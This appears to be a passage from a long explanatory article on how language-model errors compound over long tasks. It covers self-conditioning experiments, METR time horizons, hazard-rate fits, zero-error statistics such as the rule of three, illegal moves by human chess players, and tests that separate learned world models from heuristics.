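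Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy. Deleting older turns from the context helped. This works for a running sum, where the model needs only its latest total, but not for a task that depends on something from much earlier.

The effect disappeared in this test when models used a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before each answer, as reinforcement learning has trained them to do. Qwen3 models in this mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong totals as after a perfect one. Gemma 3 models with written-out steps in their history still self-conditioned, so writing out the steps was not enough by itself. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference: reinforcement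 learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts its reasoning afresh each turn.

Thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of error in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check these before writing their own. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41% with one wrong solution and to 30% with two. The strongest models were much less affected. With one wrong solution, the change in GPT-5's accuracy on four sets of contest problems ranged from a 1-point gain to a 6-point loss. Most models did worse even when told that the solution was wrong.

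The two results are compatible. In the running sum, a thinking model can work out the new total without relying on the reasoning behind its earlier mistakes, whereas a wrong solution to the same problem suggests a particular line of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, and found that new attempts resembled the wrong one the model had been shown. But many of these wrong solutions came from other models, so the experiment only partly tests how models respond to their own errors.

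There is also evidence from less artificial tasks. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that in long written answers, earlier errors and length each reduce later accuracy. For agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of repeated runs in which one departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would also depart from it. The comparison held the model and task fixed, so the rise isn't just due to hard tasks having more errors. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' records of failed agent runs and judged that between 20% and 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step in a run was the mistake.

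### Different parts of one task

A single error rate can hide large differences within a task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time, with thinking mode off. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, copy a code, and report whether the code had appeared before.

Over 20 runs, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps. The error rate for adding and copying stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% in every part of the run. But the hazard rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

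Much of this rise came from the task getting harder. A code from 300 steps ago can't reappear until step 301, and the model often missed repeats from that far back. It missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps back no more often late in the run than early on. It also reported new codes as old ones more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterward. By then there were many more old codes to confuse them with.

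Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Every later count was wrong compared with the true count, but would be correct under the scoring rule Sinha and colleagues used, because the model added one each time. So whether an error raises the later error rate can depend entirely on the scoring rule. A reminder of the true count before each record corrected the counter within two steps.

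### How far models get in one reply

Thinking also lets a model take many more steps before it answers. In the single-reply version of the sum, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than a few words without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version, could add up more than 100. The table compares GPT-5's result with those of three other leading models of 2025, again at an 80% success rate, and gives the constant error rate that each result implies.

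| Model | Words in the list | Error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

If the real error rate rises along the list, these figures are averages over the whole list and can't be used to predict success at other lengths. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models repetitive tasks, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet or adding two long numbers. They measured how often the entire answer was correct at each length.

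The constant-error formula failed on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped faster than exponentially. Hou and colleagues describe this with an error rate per position that grows with the total length N:

P(whole answer correct) = exp(−b × N × aᴺ⁻¹)

Here b is the error rate for a string of length one, and a is the factor by which it grows with each extra position. If a is 1, this is almost the same as the constant-error formula. Suppose b is 0.1% and a is 1.01. The chance of a perfect answer is then 77% at 100 positions, compared with 90% at a constant error rate, and 0.3% at 300 positions, compared with 74%. Several other curves fitted the data about as well, so the evidence supports a faster-than-exponential drop but not this particular formula.

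A mixture of easy and hard strings can't explain that drop, because mixing different constant error rates makes accuracy fall more slowly than exponentially. But the result doesn't show where in the string the errors occur. A model might make more errors towards the end of a long string, which would mean the hazard rate rises within a task. Or it might be less accurate from the first letter because the string is long, in which case the hazard rate could be constant within each task but higher in longer ones.

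A more recent result comes from the MD5 calculation described earlier, with its 196 dependent tool calls. In the version where ordinary software did the arithmetic, Pai and Xian got a final code in 34 runs, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. A constant accuracy of 99% per call would give a success rate of only 14%, and reaching 62% requires about 99.75% per call. But another 71 runs on the same service never produced a code, some because the model looped or stopped early and some because the researchers aborted them. Counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy per call to 99.2%.

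Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the context. This complicates the suggestion that deleting it protects thinking models from their past errors. The visible replies in the running sum contained everything the model needed, but in the MD5 task the model seems to have used its reasoning to keep its place.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

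People sometimes mistake a long run of correct steps for proof of understanding, or failure on a long task for proof that a model can't do the task at all. The second mistake was the central issue in a dispute over Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. As they added disks, the models' accuracy eventually fell to zero. They concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder puzzles.

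The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and squares the chance of a perfect solution. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99.9% per move, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% |

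The model is exactly as good at choosing a move with 13 disks as with 5, even though a graph of its results by number of disks looks like a sudden loss of ability at around ten.

Sinha and colleagues make this case against the Apple paper by Shojaee and colleagues. They argue that the models must have had the correct plan, because they followed it for many moves before they went wrong. This would also explain why the models did no better when the prompt included the solution method, a result that surprised Shojaee and colleagues. If the errors come from carrying out the plan, supplying the plan shouldn't help much.

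Another objection is the widely held view, described in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the models failed because a full list of moves approached or exceeded the maximum length of a reply. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports preliminary tests that avoided this limit by asking for a short program that prints the solution. For 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, several leading models wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. They may have remembered the program, since it is a standard textbook exercise, but a model that can write it doesn't lack the method.

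Compounding errors don't explain everything in the Apple results. If a model solves the six-disk puzzle 90% of the time, a constant error rate predicts 65% at eight disks, so a much steeper fall needs another cause. Shojaee and colleagues also found that near the point of collapse the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below the length limit. Neither a constant error rate nor a full context would make a model write less. This may be a weakness in how these models handled long tasks, but it is different from being unable to work out the next move. GPT-4.1 mini's later success on the 20-disk puzzle, described earlier, supports that distinction.

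### METR's time horizon

The steps in an agent's task are often hard to count or compare, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. For each model, METR plots the success rate against the logarithm of human time and fits an S-shaped curve. The time at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, it was 59 minutes. This is the time a skilled person would need, and the agent might take much more or less.

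METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Zhao fitted curves to a later release of METR's data and estimated a horizon of 1,029 minutes, or about 17 hours, for GPT-5.2.

In 2025 Ord proposed that a constant hazard rate per minute of human time could explain the shape of these curves. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

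Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

People didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would predict 0.4% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. (Ord predicts 6.25%, which is too high because he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of with each extra hour and a half.) Perhaps people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also noted that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which could produce the same shape.

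### A hazard rate that seems to fall

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It has the form

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

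This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The table shows what the three values of k imply for agents or people with the same 50% horizon:

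| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones. If that horizon is an hour, the longest task an agent could finish 99% of the time would take a person 52 seconds if k is 1, but only 3 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does. He concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

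A falling hazard rate has several possible explanations. The agent might become more reliable once it has understood the task. Comments on *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, a LessWrong post about METR's graph, suggest others. Every task may include a fixed difficulty, such as understanding the instructions, that makes up more of a short task. Long tasks may contain more repetition or offer more alternative routes to the goal. METR could also have underestimated how long the shortest tasks take people. In the last three cases, the agent needn't become more reliable while it works.

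### Why one success curve can't settle it

In November 2026, Zhao raised the mixing problem described earlier as an objection. METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard rate seem to fall.

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard rate within each task is constant. The success rates are:

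| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Two runs of the same task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 50% | 71% | 55% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 38% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0.002% | 13% | 3% |

In the "All tasks" column, nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones, just as nearly all the chess games that stayed legal for 40 moves were from common openings. The chance of failing in that column falls from 29% in the first half hour to about 8% in each half hour after the fourth hour, but this doesn't show how a typical agent's chance of failing changes during one long task.

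Zhao checked this with simulated data in which every task had a constant hazard rate but the rates differed between tasks. A Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's typical value for agents. He also proved that hazard rates that rise within every task can produce the same curves, given the right mixture of difficulties. If all tasks share one k and the mixture of difficulties is the same at every length, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the true k within tasks is at least 0.6. The hazard rate within tasks could therefore be falling, constant or rising.

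Running the same task twice gives the missing information, as in the earlier chess example. In the table, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 38%, the same as for a single run of a two-hour task, because the hazard rate is constant. If the hazard rate fell as the task went on, an error would be less likely in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new one, so the two-hour run would succeed more often than the pair of one-hour runs. If the hazard rate rose, the pair would succeed more often.

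Zhao measures this by how much longer a single-run task must be to have the same success rate as the pair. He expresses the increase in length as a number of doublings, which equals 1/k under his model. A value of 1 means the hazard rate is constant, above 1 means it falls, and below 1 means it rises.

### Results from repeated runs

METR ran many of its tasks several times and published the results of each run. Zhao applied the method to two releases of this data. No model in either release had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, so he found no evidence that hazard rates fall within tasks.

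For the strongest models, the estimates suggested the opposite. In the first release, all five had intervals entirely below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54). At that value, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a task of about 74 minutes succeeds. If the hazard rate were constant, the longer task would have to take two hours.

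The second release gave weaker support. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and three of these had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, leaving out those with estimated times, none of the ten models had an interval below 1.

The results also depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task must be independent once the difficulty of the task is fixed. A fault that affects several runs at once makes them agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard rate. Comparing runs from different batches removes only some of this problem.
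- The mixture of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length.
- METR must not have chosen which tasks to repeat in a way that distorts the comparison, for example by repeating the hard long ones more often.
- The success curve for single runs must have the S-shape that METR assumes.
- A one-hour task must be like the first hour of a two-hour task. Without this, the results say nothing about how the hazard rate changes while an agent works.

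The last assumption is the most doubtful. A task that takes a person eight hours usually involves more than repeating the work of a one-hour task. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs, Zhao's estimates would fall below 1 even if no agent got worse as it worked.

The LessWrong post suggests how the hazard rate could appear to rise without any such decline. It treats human time as a rough count of subtasks and the hazard rate as the share of subtasks that an agent can't yet do. In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds at 98% of subtasks and always fails at the other 2%. Across many tasks, its success rate falls exponentially with length and reaches 50% at about 34 subtasks, exactly as if it had a 2% chance of a random slip on each subtask. But repeated runs of any one task always give the same result. Zhao's method would show a very steeply rising hazard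 rate in this case, because the agent is certain to succeed until it reaches the first impossible subtask and then certain to fail. Real agents are less extreme, but not by much. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, such as the first hour, the first two hours and all of a software project. They could also plant errors partway through, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum, to see whether a mistake makes the rest of the task harder or the agent would have failed at that point anyway.

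## How much a run of correct moves reveals about the error rate

The constant-error formula gives the chance of a clean run for a known error rate, but with a real model we usually have the run and want the error rate. Suppose a model has played 40 moves, all legal. Its error rate could be zero or it could be 2%, because a model with a 2% error rate plays 40 legal moves in a row 45% of the time. The rate is very unlikely to be 20%, which would produce such a run only once in about 7,500 attempts.

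### The rule of three

One way to draw the line is to find the error rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)⁴⁰ = 0.05

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

A model with an error rate above 7.2% would make 40 legal moves in a row less than 5% of the time, so 7.2% is called the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

The bound for n moves is about 3/n when e is small. Taking logarithms of (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − e) = −2.996, and ln(1 − e) is close to −e for small e. For 40 moves, 3/n gives 7.5%, which is slightly too high. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, found by a simple search that 3/(n + 1.7) is more accurate, and it gives 7.2%.

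Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known in medicine with their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They warned surgeons not to call a technique safe based on one small series.

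For a chess model, 100 correct moves in a row lower the upper bound on the error rate to 3%, and 1,000 lower it to 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct moves in a row, or 75 games of 40 moves each.

The derivation assumes that the moves are independent, but moves from a single game may not be. In the extreme case, a model gets either every move in a game right or every move wrong. Then 40 legal moves from one game count as one observation, and the upper bound on the share of games that go wrong is 95%.

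### Laplace's rule of succession

The 7.2% bound doesn't mean that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 7.2%. That claim would require a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned to the possible error rates before the model has played a move.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, gives the derivation. A model with accuracy p plays n legal moves in a row with probability pⁿ, so after such a run each value of p gets a weight of pⁿ. The chance that the next move is also legal is the weighted average of p:

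∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 40 legal moves, the chance that the next one is legal is 41/42, or 97.6%. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 1,826,213 days long and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell notes that Laplace received a lot of ridicule for this.

The same prior gives a 95% probability that the chess model's error rate is below 7.0%, which is close to the upper bound. The chance that the next 40 moves are all legal is 41/81, or 51%. So if the uniform prior is reasonable, one game without illegal moves is a fairly weak basis for predicting another.

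A uniform prior is often unsuitable. It puts half of its probability on error rates above 50%, which is a strange thing to expect from a model trained on millions of chess games. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters when there are no errors to count. In their example, doctors give 167 patients a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior based on that figure, the same data give a 95% bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth as high. Similarly, someone who has already watched similar models play thousands of moves should base their prior on those results.

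### From high accuracy to knowledge of the rules

The argument that a clean game shows knowledge of chess first infers high per-step accuracy from the run, then infers knowledge of the rules from that accuracy. The rule of three and Laplace's rule support only the first inference. They use only the number of moves and the number of errors, so they would give the same results for a program that copied its moves from a hidden list of legal ones.

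To judge whether a model that plays a run of legal moves knows the rules, we need to compare how well different explanations predict the run. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a model that knows the rules plays a legal move 99.95% of the time, which allows for occasional slips. It would play 40 legal moves in a row with probability 0.9995⁴⁰, or 98%. The table compares it with models that rely on habits instead of the rules.

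| Rival's accuracy per move | Rival's chance of 40 legal moves | Likelihood ratio for the rule-knower | Clean moves needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.013% | 7,400 to 1 | 14 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 66 to 1 | 29 |
| 95% | 13% | 7.6 to 1 | 59 |
| 99% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 | 314 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 1.02 to 1 | about 6,000 |

The likelihood ratio multiplies whatever odds a person started with. Someone who thought the rule-knower and the rival equally likely would, after 40 legal moves, be almost certain of the rule-knower if the rival's accuracy was 80%, but only 59% sure if it was 99%. A rival with the same accuracy as the rule-knower, 99.95%, would produce clean runs just as often, so no number of legal moves could tell them apart.

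Two people who disagree about what an error-free game proves may agree on the arithmetic but have different alternative explanations in mind. One such game is overwhelming evidence against crude guessing, but it does little to distinguish sound rules from a large set of good habits. How accurate such habits can be has to be measured in experiments on models that lack sound rules.

The choice of rival matters just as much if we don't fix its accuracy at a single number. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, point out that Laplace's uniform prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that every future trial will succeed, however long the run of successes. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this by giving that hypothesis a probability of one half and spreading the other half evenly over all values of p. With this prior, the probability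 that the model will always play legally is 41/42 after 40 legal moves.

The likelihood ratio of 41 in favor of a model that never errs is high mostly because the alternative is weak. The evenly spread alternative treated an accuracy of 10% as just as likely as 99%, so it gave the run a low probability. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a formula for the ratio against stronger alternatives, n/α + 1, where n is the number of correct steps and the alternative's expected accuracy is α/(α + 1). If that expected accuracy is 99%, α is 99 and the ratio falls to 1.4.

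### One illegal move against hundreds of legal ones

Against the 99% rival, each legal move multiplies the odds in favour of the rule-knower by 0.9995/0.99, or about 1.0096, so it takes 314 legal moves to reach 20 to 1. An illegal move has a probability of 1% for the rival and 0.05% for the rule-knower, so it shifts the odds by a factor of 20 in the rival's favour and cancels about 314 legal moves.

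This asymmetry arises because both models nearly always play legal moves, so a legal move hardly distinguishes them. But the rule-knower plays illegal moves only one-twentieth as often as the other model.

A long enough run of legal moves can still outweigh an illegal one. With 449 legal moves and one illegal move, roughly the rate calculated earlier for GPT-5.4, the evidence favours the 99.95% model over the 99% model by 3.6 to 1. It favours the 99% model only when illegal moves are more frequent than about one in 315.

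These figures also depend on how accurate we assume a player who knows the rules would be. If we assume 99.999%, 40 legal moves would still favor knowledge of the rules by only 1.5 to 1 over the 99% rival, but one illegal move would favor the rival by 1,000 to 1. If we assumed 100%, a single illegal move would rule out knowledge of the rules, but professional chess players know the rules and still sometimes make illegal moves.

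### Illegal moves by people who know the rules

In the first round of the 2017 World Blitz Championship, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, put grandmaster Ernesto Inarkiev in check. Instead of getting out of check, Inarkiev gave check with his knight, which broke a rule that beginners learn in their first lesson. Shah (2017), in *The Carlsen - Inarkiev controversy*, reports that Carlsen didn't notice and moved his own king. In 1992, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov also gave check while his own king was in check, with ten seconds left in a game against Alexander Chernin, according to US Chess Trust's *Can A Former World Champion Make An Illegal Move?*

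Time pressure explains many of these cases, but players also forget what happened earlier in a game. At the 2019 European Women's Championship, Maria Gevorgyan moved a rook, moved it back and later castled with it, which is illegal. Neither her opponent, an International Master, nor the arbiters noticed, although the live broadcast stopped at that move (Shah, 2019, *The castling rule was broken, but no one noticed!*). Viktor Korchnoi, who twice played for the world title, did the same in 1995, and an arbiter found the error only after move 47, by replaying the game on a computer (ChessBase, *apropos illegal castling*). In a 1973 game in Dublin, White castled twice (IRLchess, *Heidenfeld-Kerins, Dublin 1973*).

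Illegal moves also happen in blindfold chess, the closest human comparison to a model that has only the list of moves. The Independent's *Chess* reports "even illegal moves" in some blindfold games between top players at the Melody Amber tournament. In the 2011 tournament, Hikaru Nakamura and Carlsen played several moves that made no sense on the real board. Datta (2011) explains in *Chess #671* that both thought a black bishop on e5 was on f6.

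A player who knows every rule but misplaces a piece once in a hundred moves would make illegal moves about as often as the 99%-accurate rival, so you can't tell from an illegal move which of the two made it.

In standard chess games, a player's first illegal move adds two minutes to the opponent's clock and the second loses the game, according to ChessBase's *Illegal moves and irregularities*. But human and model figures may not count the same thing, because players can also be penalised for physical errors that a language model can't make. *Article 7* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, penalises pressing the clock without moving and castling with two hands. At the 2025 World Blitz Championship, Carlsen knocked over most of the pieces and pressed the clock before he had put them all back, which was illegal according to FIDE's *Magnus Carlsen and Bibisara Assaubayeva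 win World Blitz crowns* (2025).

All these cases became known because they were unusual. They prove that the human error rate is above zero, but we can't determine from them whether it is one in 2,000 moves, as in the 99.95% example, or one in a million.

Grandmasters have also played legally for decades without knowing all the rules. *Do Grandmasters Know The Rules Of Chess?*, an article on Chess.com, describes a game in which Yuri Averbakh believed his opponent had castled illegally because the rook had crossed an attacked square, though only the king is barred from doing so. Like the habit of always promoting to a queen, this false belief would never lead to an illegal move.

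During a 1974 match game against Karpov, Korchnoi had to ask the arbiter whether he could castle. *Castling in Chess* quotes him as saying that the question had not come up in 2,500 games. At 40 moves a game, that is about 100,000 moves. If they were all legal, the rule of three would put his error rate below 0.003%, even though he had a gap in his knowledge of the rules.

### How the moves were selected

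People who share a model's games often choose the most striking ones. A model with 95% accuracy per move has a 13% chance of a clean 40-move game. If someone plays 20 games with it and posts the best, that game has a 94% chance of being clean. The rule-knower's best game is almost certain to be clean too, so the likelihood ratio drops from 7.6 to about 1.07. Reporting the longest run from a large number of moves creates the same problem. Selection can also make a model look worse, since videos of ChatGPT inventing absurd moves are more fun to watch than videos of it playing normally. The player who posted the 2023 games described earlier avoided the problem for GPT-3.5 by including every game, but included only some of the games against GPT-4.

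Unreported retries have a similar effect. If a model makes a legal move 90% of the time and gets a second attempt after each illegal one, its recorded accuracy rises to 99%, assuming the attempts are independent. Its chance of a 40-move game with no recorded errors rises from 1.5% to 67%.

It also matters why the run ended. If a run of 40 legal moves stopped because the game was over, the record contains no errors, but if it stopped because move 41 was illegal, the record contains one. When the illegal move is counted, the evidence favors the 99% rival by 14 to 1, but leaving it out makes the evidence favor the rule-knower by 1.5 to 1. Under Laplace's rule, counting the illegal move lowers the chance that the next move is legal from 97.6% to 95.3% (41/43).

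The rule of three works better in this case. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* describes a simulation of a production line in which an inspector tests items until one is faulty, then calculates 3/n as an upper bound on the fault rate, where n is the number of good items before the fault. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of three fault rates, the true rate was below the bound about 95% of the time. If the true rate is e, the bound is too low only when more than 3/e good items come before the first fault, which has a probability of about exp(−3), or 5%.

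The most important kind of selection can happen even when someone reports every move. Many chess moves, such as common opening moves and recaptures, are easy to get right. Suppose 36 of the 40 moves are like this, and a model that doesn't know the rules never gets them wrong. Only the other four test whether the model knows the rules. Four legal moves in a row put the upper bound on the error rate at 53%, rather than the 7.2% that 40 would give. A model that was right 90% of the time in those four positions would get through all 40 moves 66% of the time.

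Each legal move is more informative in harder positions. If a rival's habits produced an illegal move half the time in some set of positions, while the rule-knower kept its 99.95% accuracy, five legal moves there would favour the rule-knower by 32 to 1. In ordinary positions, it would take a run of more than 300 legal moves to favour the rule-knower as strongly over the 99% rival.

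## Tests that separate learned rules from habits that usually work

When legal moves are easy to find, a model can make them without knowing any of the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a much simpler game than chess. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns, as in Connect 4, until the grid is full. The only rule is that nobody can drop a disk into a full column.

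Suppose a model picks one of the seven columns at random on every turn, whatever the state of the board. If each column holds 1,000 disks, the model's choice is legal in more than 99% of positions. When it plays both sides, the first column fills up around move 6,700 on average, and every move before that is legal. The rule of three would put the error rate after such a run below 0.05%, even though the model's choices don't depend on the board. By the end of the game, when only one column is open, six out of seven of its choices are illegal.

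Checking one move at a time misses the problem because two positions can allow the same next moves but differ in what they allow later. A column with 998 disks and a column with three are both open, but only the second will still be open after two more disks. The Myhill–Nerode theorem shows that for any two distinct states of a game like this, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence can be long, so a good test has to look more than one move ahead.

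### Good directions from a wrong map

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a compass direction for each turn. They trained one network on shortest routes. For new pairs of start and destination, it produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time, and nearly all its next turns were legal. A probe could identify the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time.

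The researchers then brought the network to the same intersection by two different routes, with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after either route, but the network often accepted different ones. It scored 0.10 on this test, where the true map scores 1. A network gives every turn some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as accepted if its probability was above 1%, and the score depends on that cut-off.

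At each turn, their detour test has a fixed probability of replacing the network's choice with a random legal one that still leaves a way to reach the destination. The test doesn't need a cut-off for which turns count as accepted. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid for this network and for another trained on random walks through the city.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
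|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes (0.99³⁸) would have no detour. That is close to the 69% figure, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network attempt an impossible turn later.

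The network trained on random walks did much better, since its training data included many odd routes. But when the researchers drew the map implied by its directions, they found streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. To test whether a network with the right map could have produced these streets through occasional slips, they took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random slips alone don't explain the network's errors.

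Detours also made an Othello network trained on championship games fail immediately, but one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for failures in chess more aggressively. They tested for soundness, which means never producing an invalid step after any valid sequence. In chess, a model with a given decoding rule is sound if it replies with a legal move after every legal series of moves that leaves one available, including series that no sensible player would produce. A single illegal reply to any of these series shows that the model is unsound. A sound model doesn't have to be able to play every legal move, so one that always promotes pawns to queens could still be sound.

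Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with the same 86-million-parameter GPT-2 design, using six collections of chess games and four training methods. Three collections contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the program Stockfish against other programs, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One training method was ordinary next-token prediction. Another taught the model to spread its probability equally over all the legal options at each token. The other two were these same methods with a board probe trained together with the model.

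On games they hadn't seen, the models trained on the largest random collection, the Stockfish games or the Lichess games played legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Each model then played Black, with greedy decoding, in 1,000 games against each of five opponents. Each game began with ten moves from a training game.

The strongest opponent tries each legal move for White and looks up the model's probabilities for the replies. It then plays the move after which some illegal reply has the highest probability. The table gives, for each of two next-token models, the share of games in which the model broke a rule. In the last column, the games began with 60 random legal moves.

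| How White chooses a legal move | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | 16 million human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97% | 39% | 86% |
| Makes the board probe as wrong as possible | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| Plays the move the model thinks least likely | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| Plays at random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Plays the move the model thinks most likely | 17% | 29% | 35% |

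None of the 24 models was sound. The 97% failure rate includes games in which the model produced the end-of-game token too early, as well as games in which it played an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity attribute 45 percentage points to illegal moves and 50 to false endings. The figure shows that failures are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often users would meet them, because an ordinary opponent couldn't see the model's probabilities.

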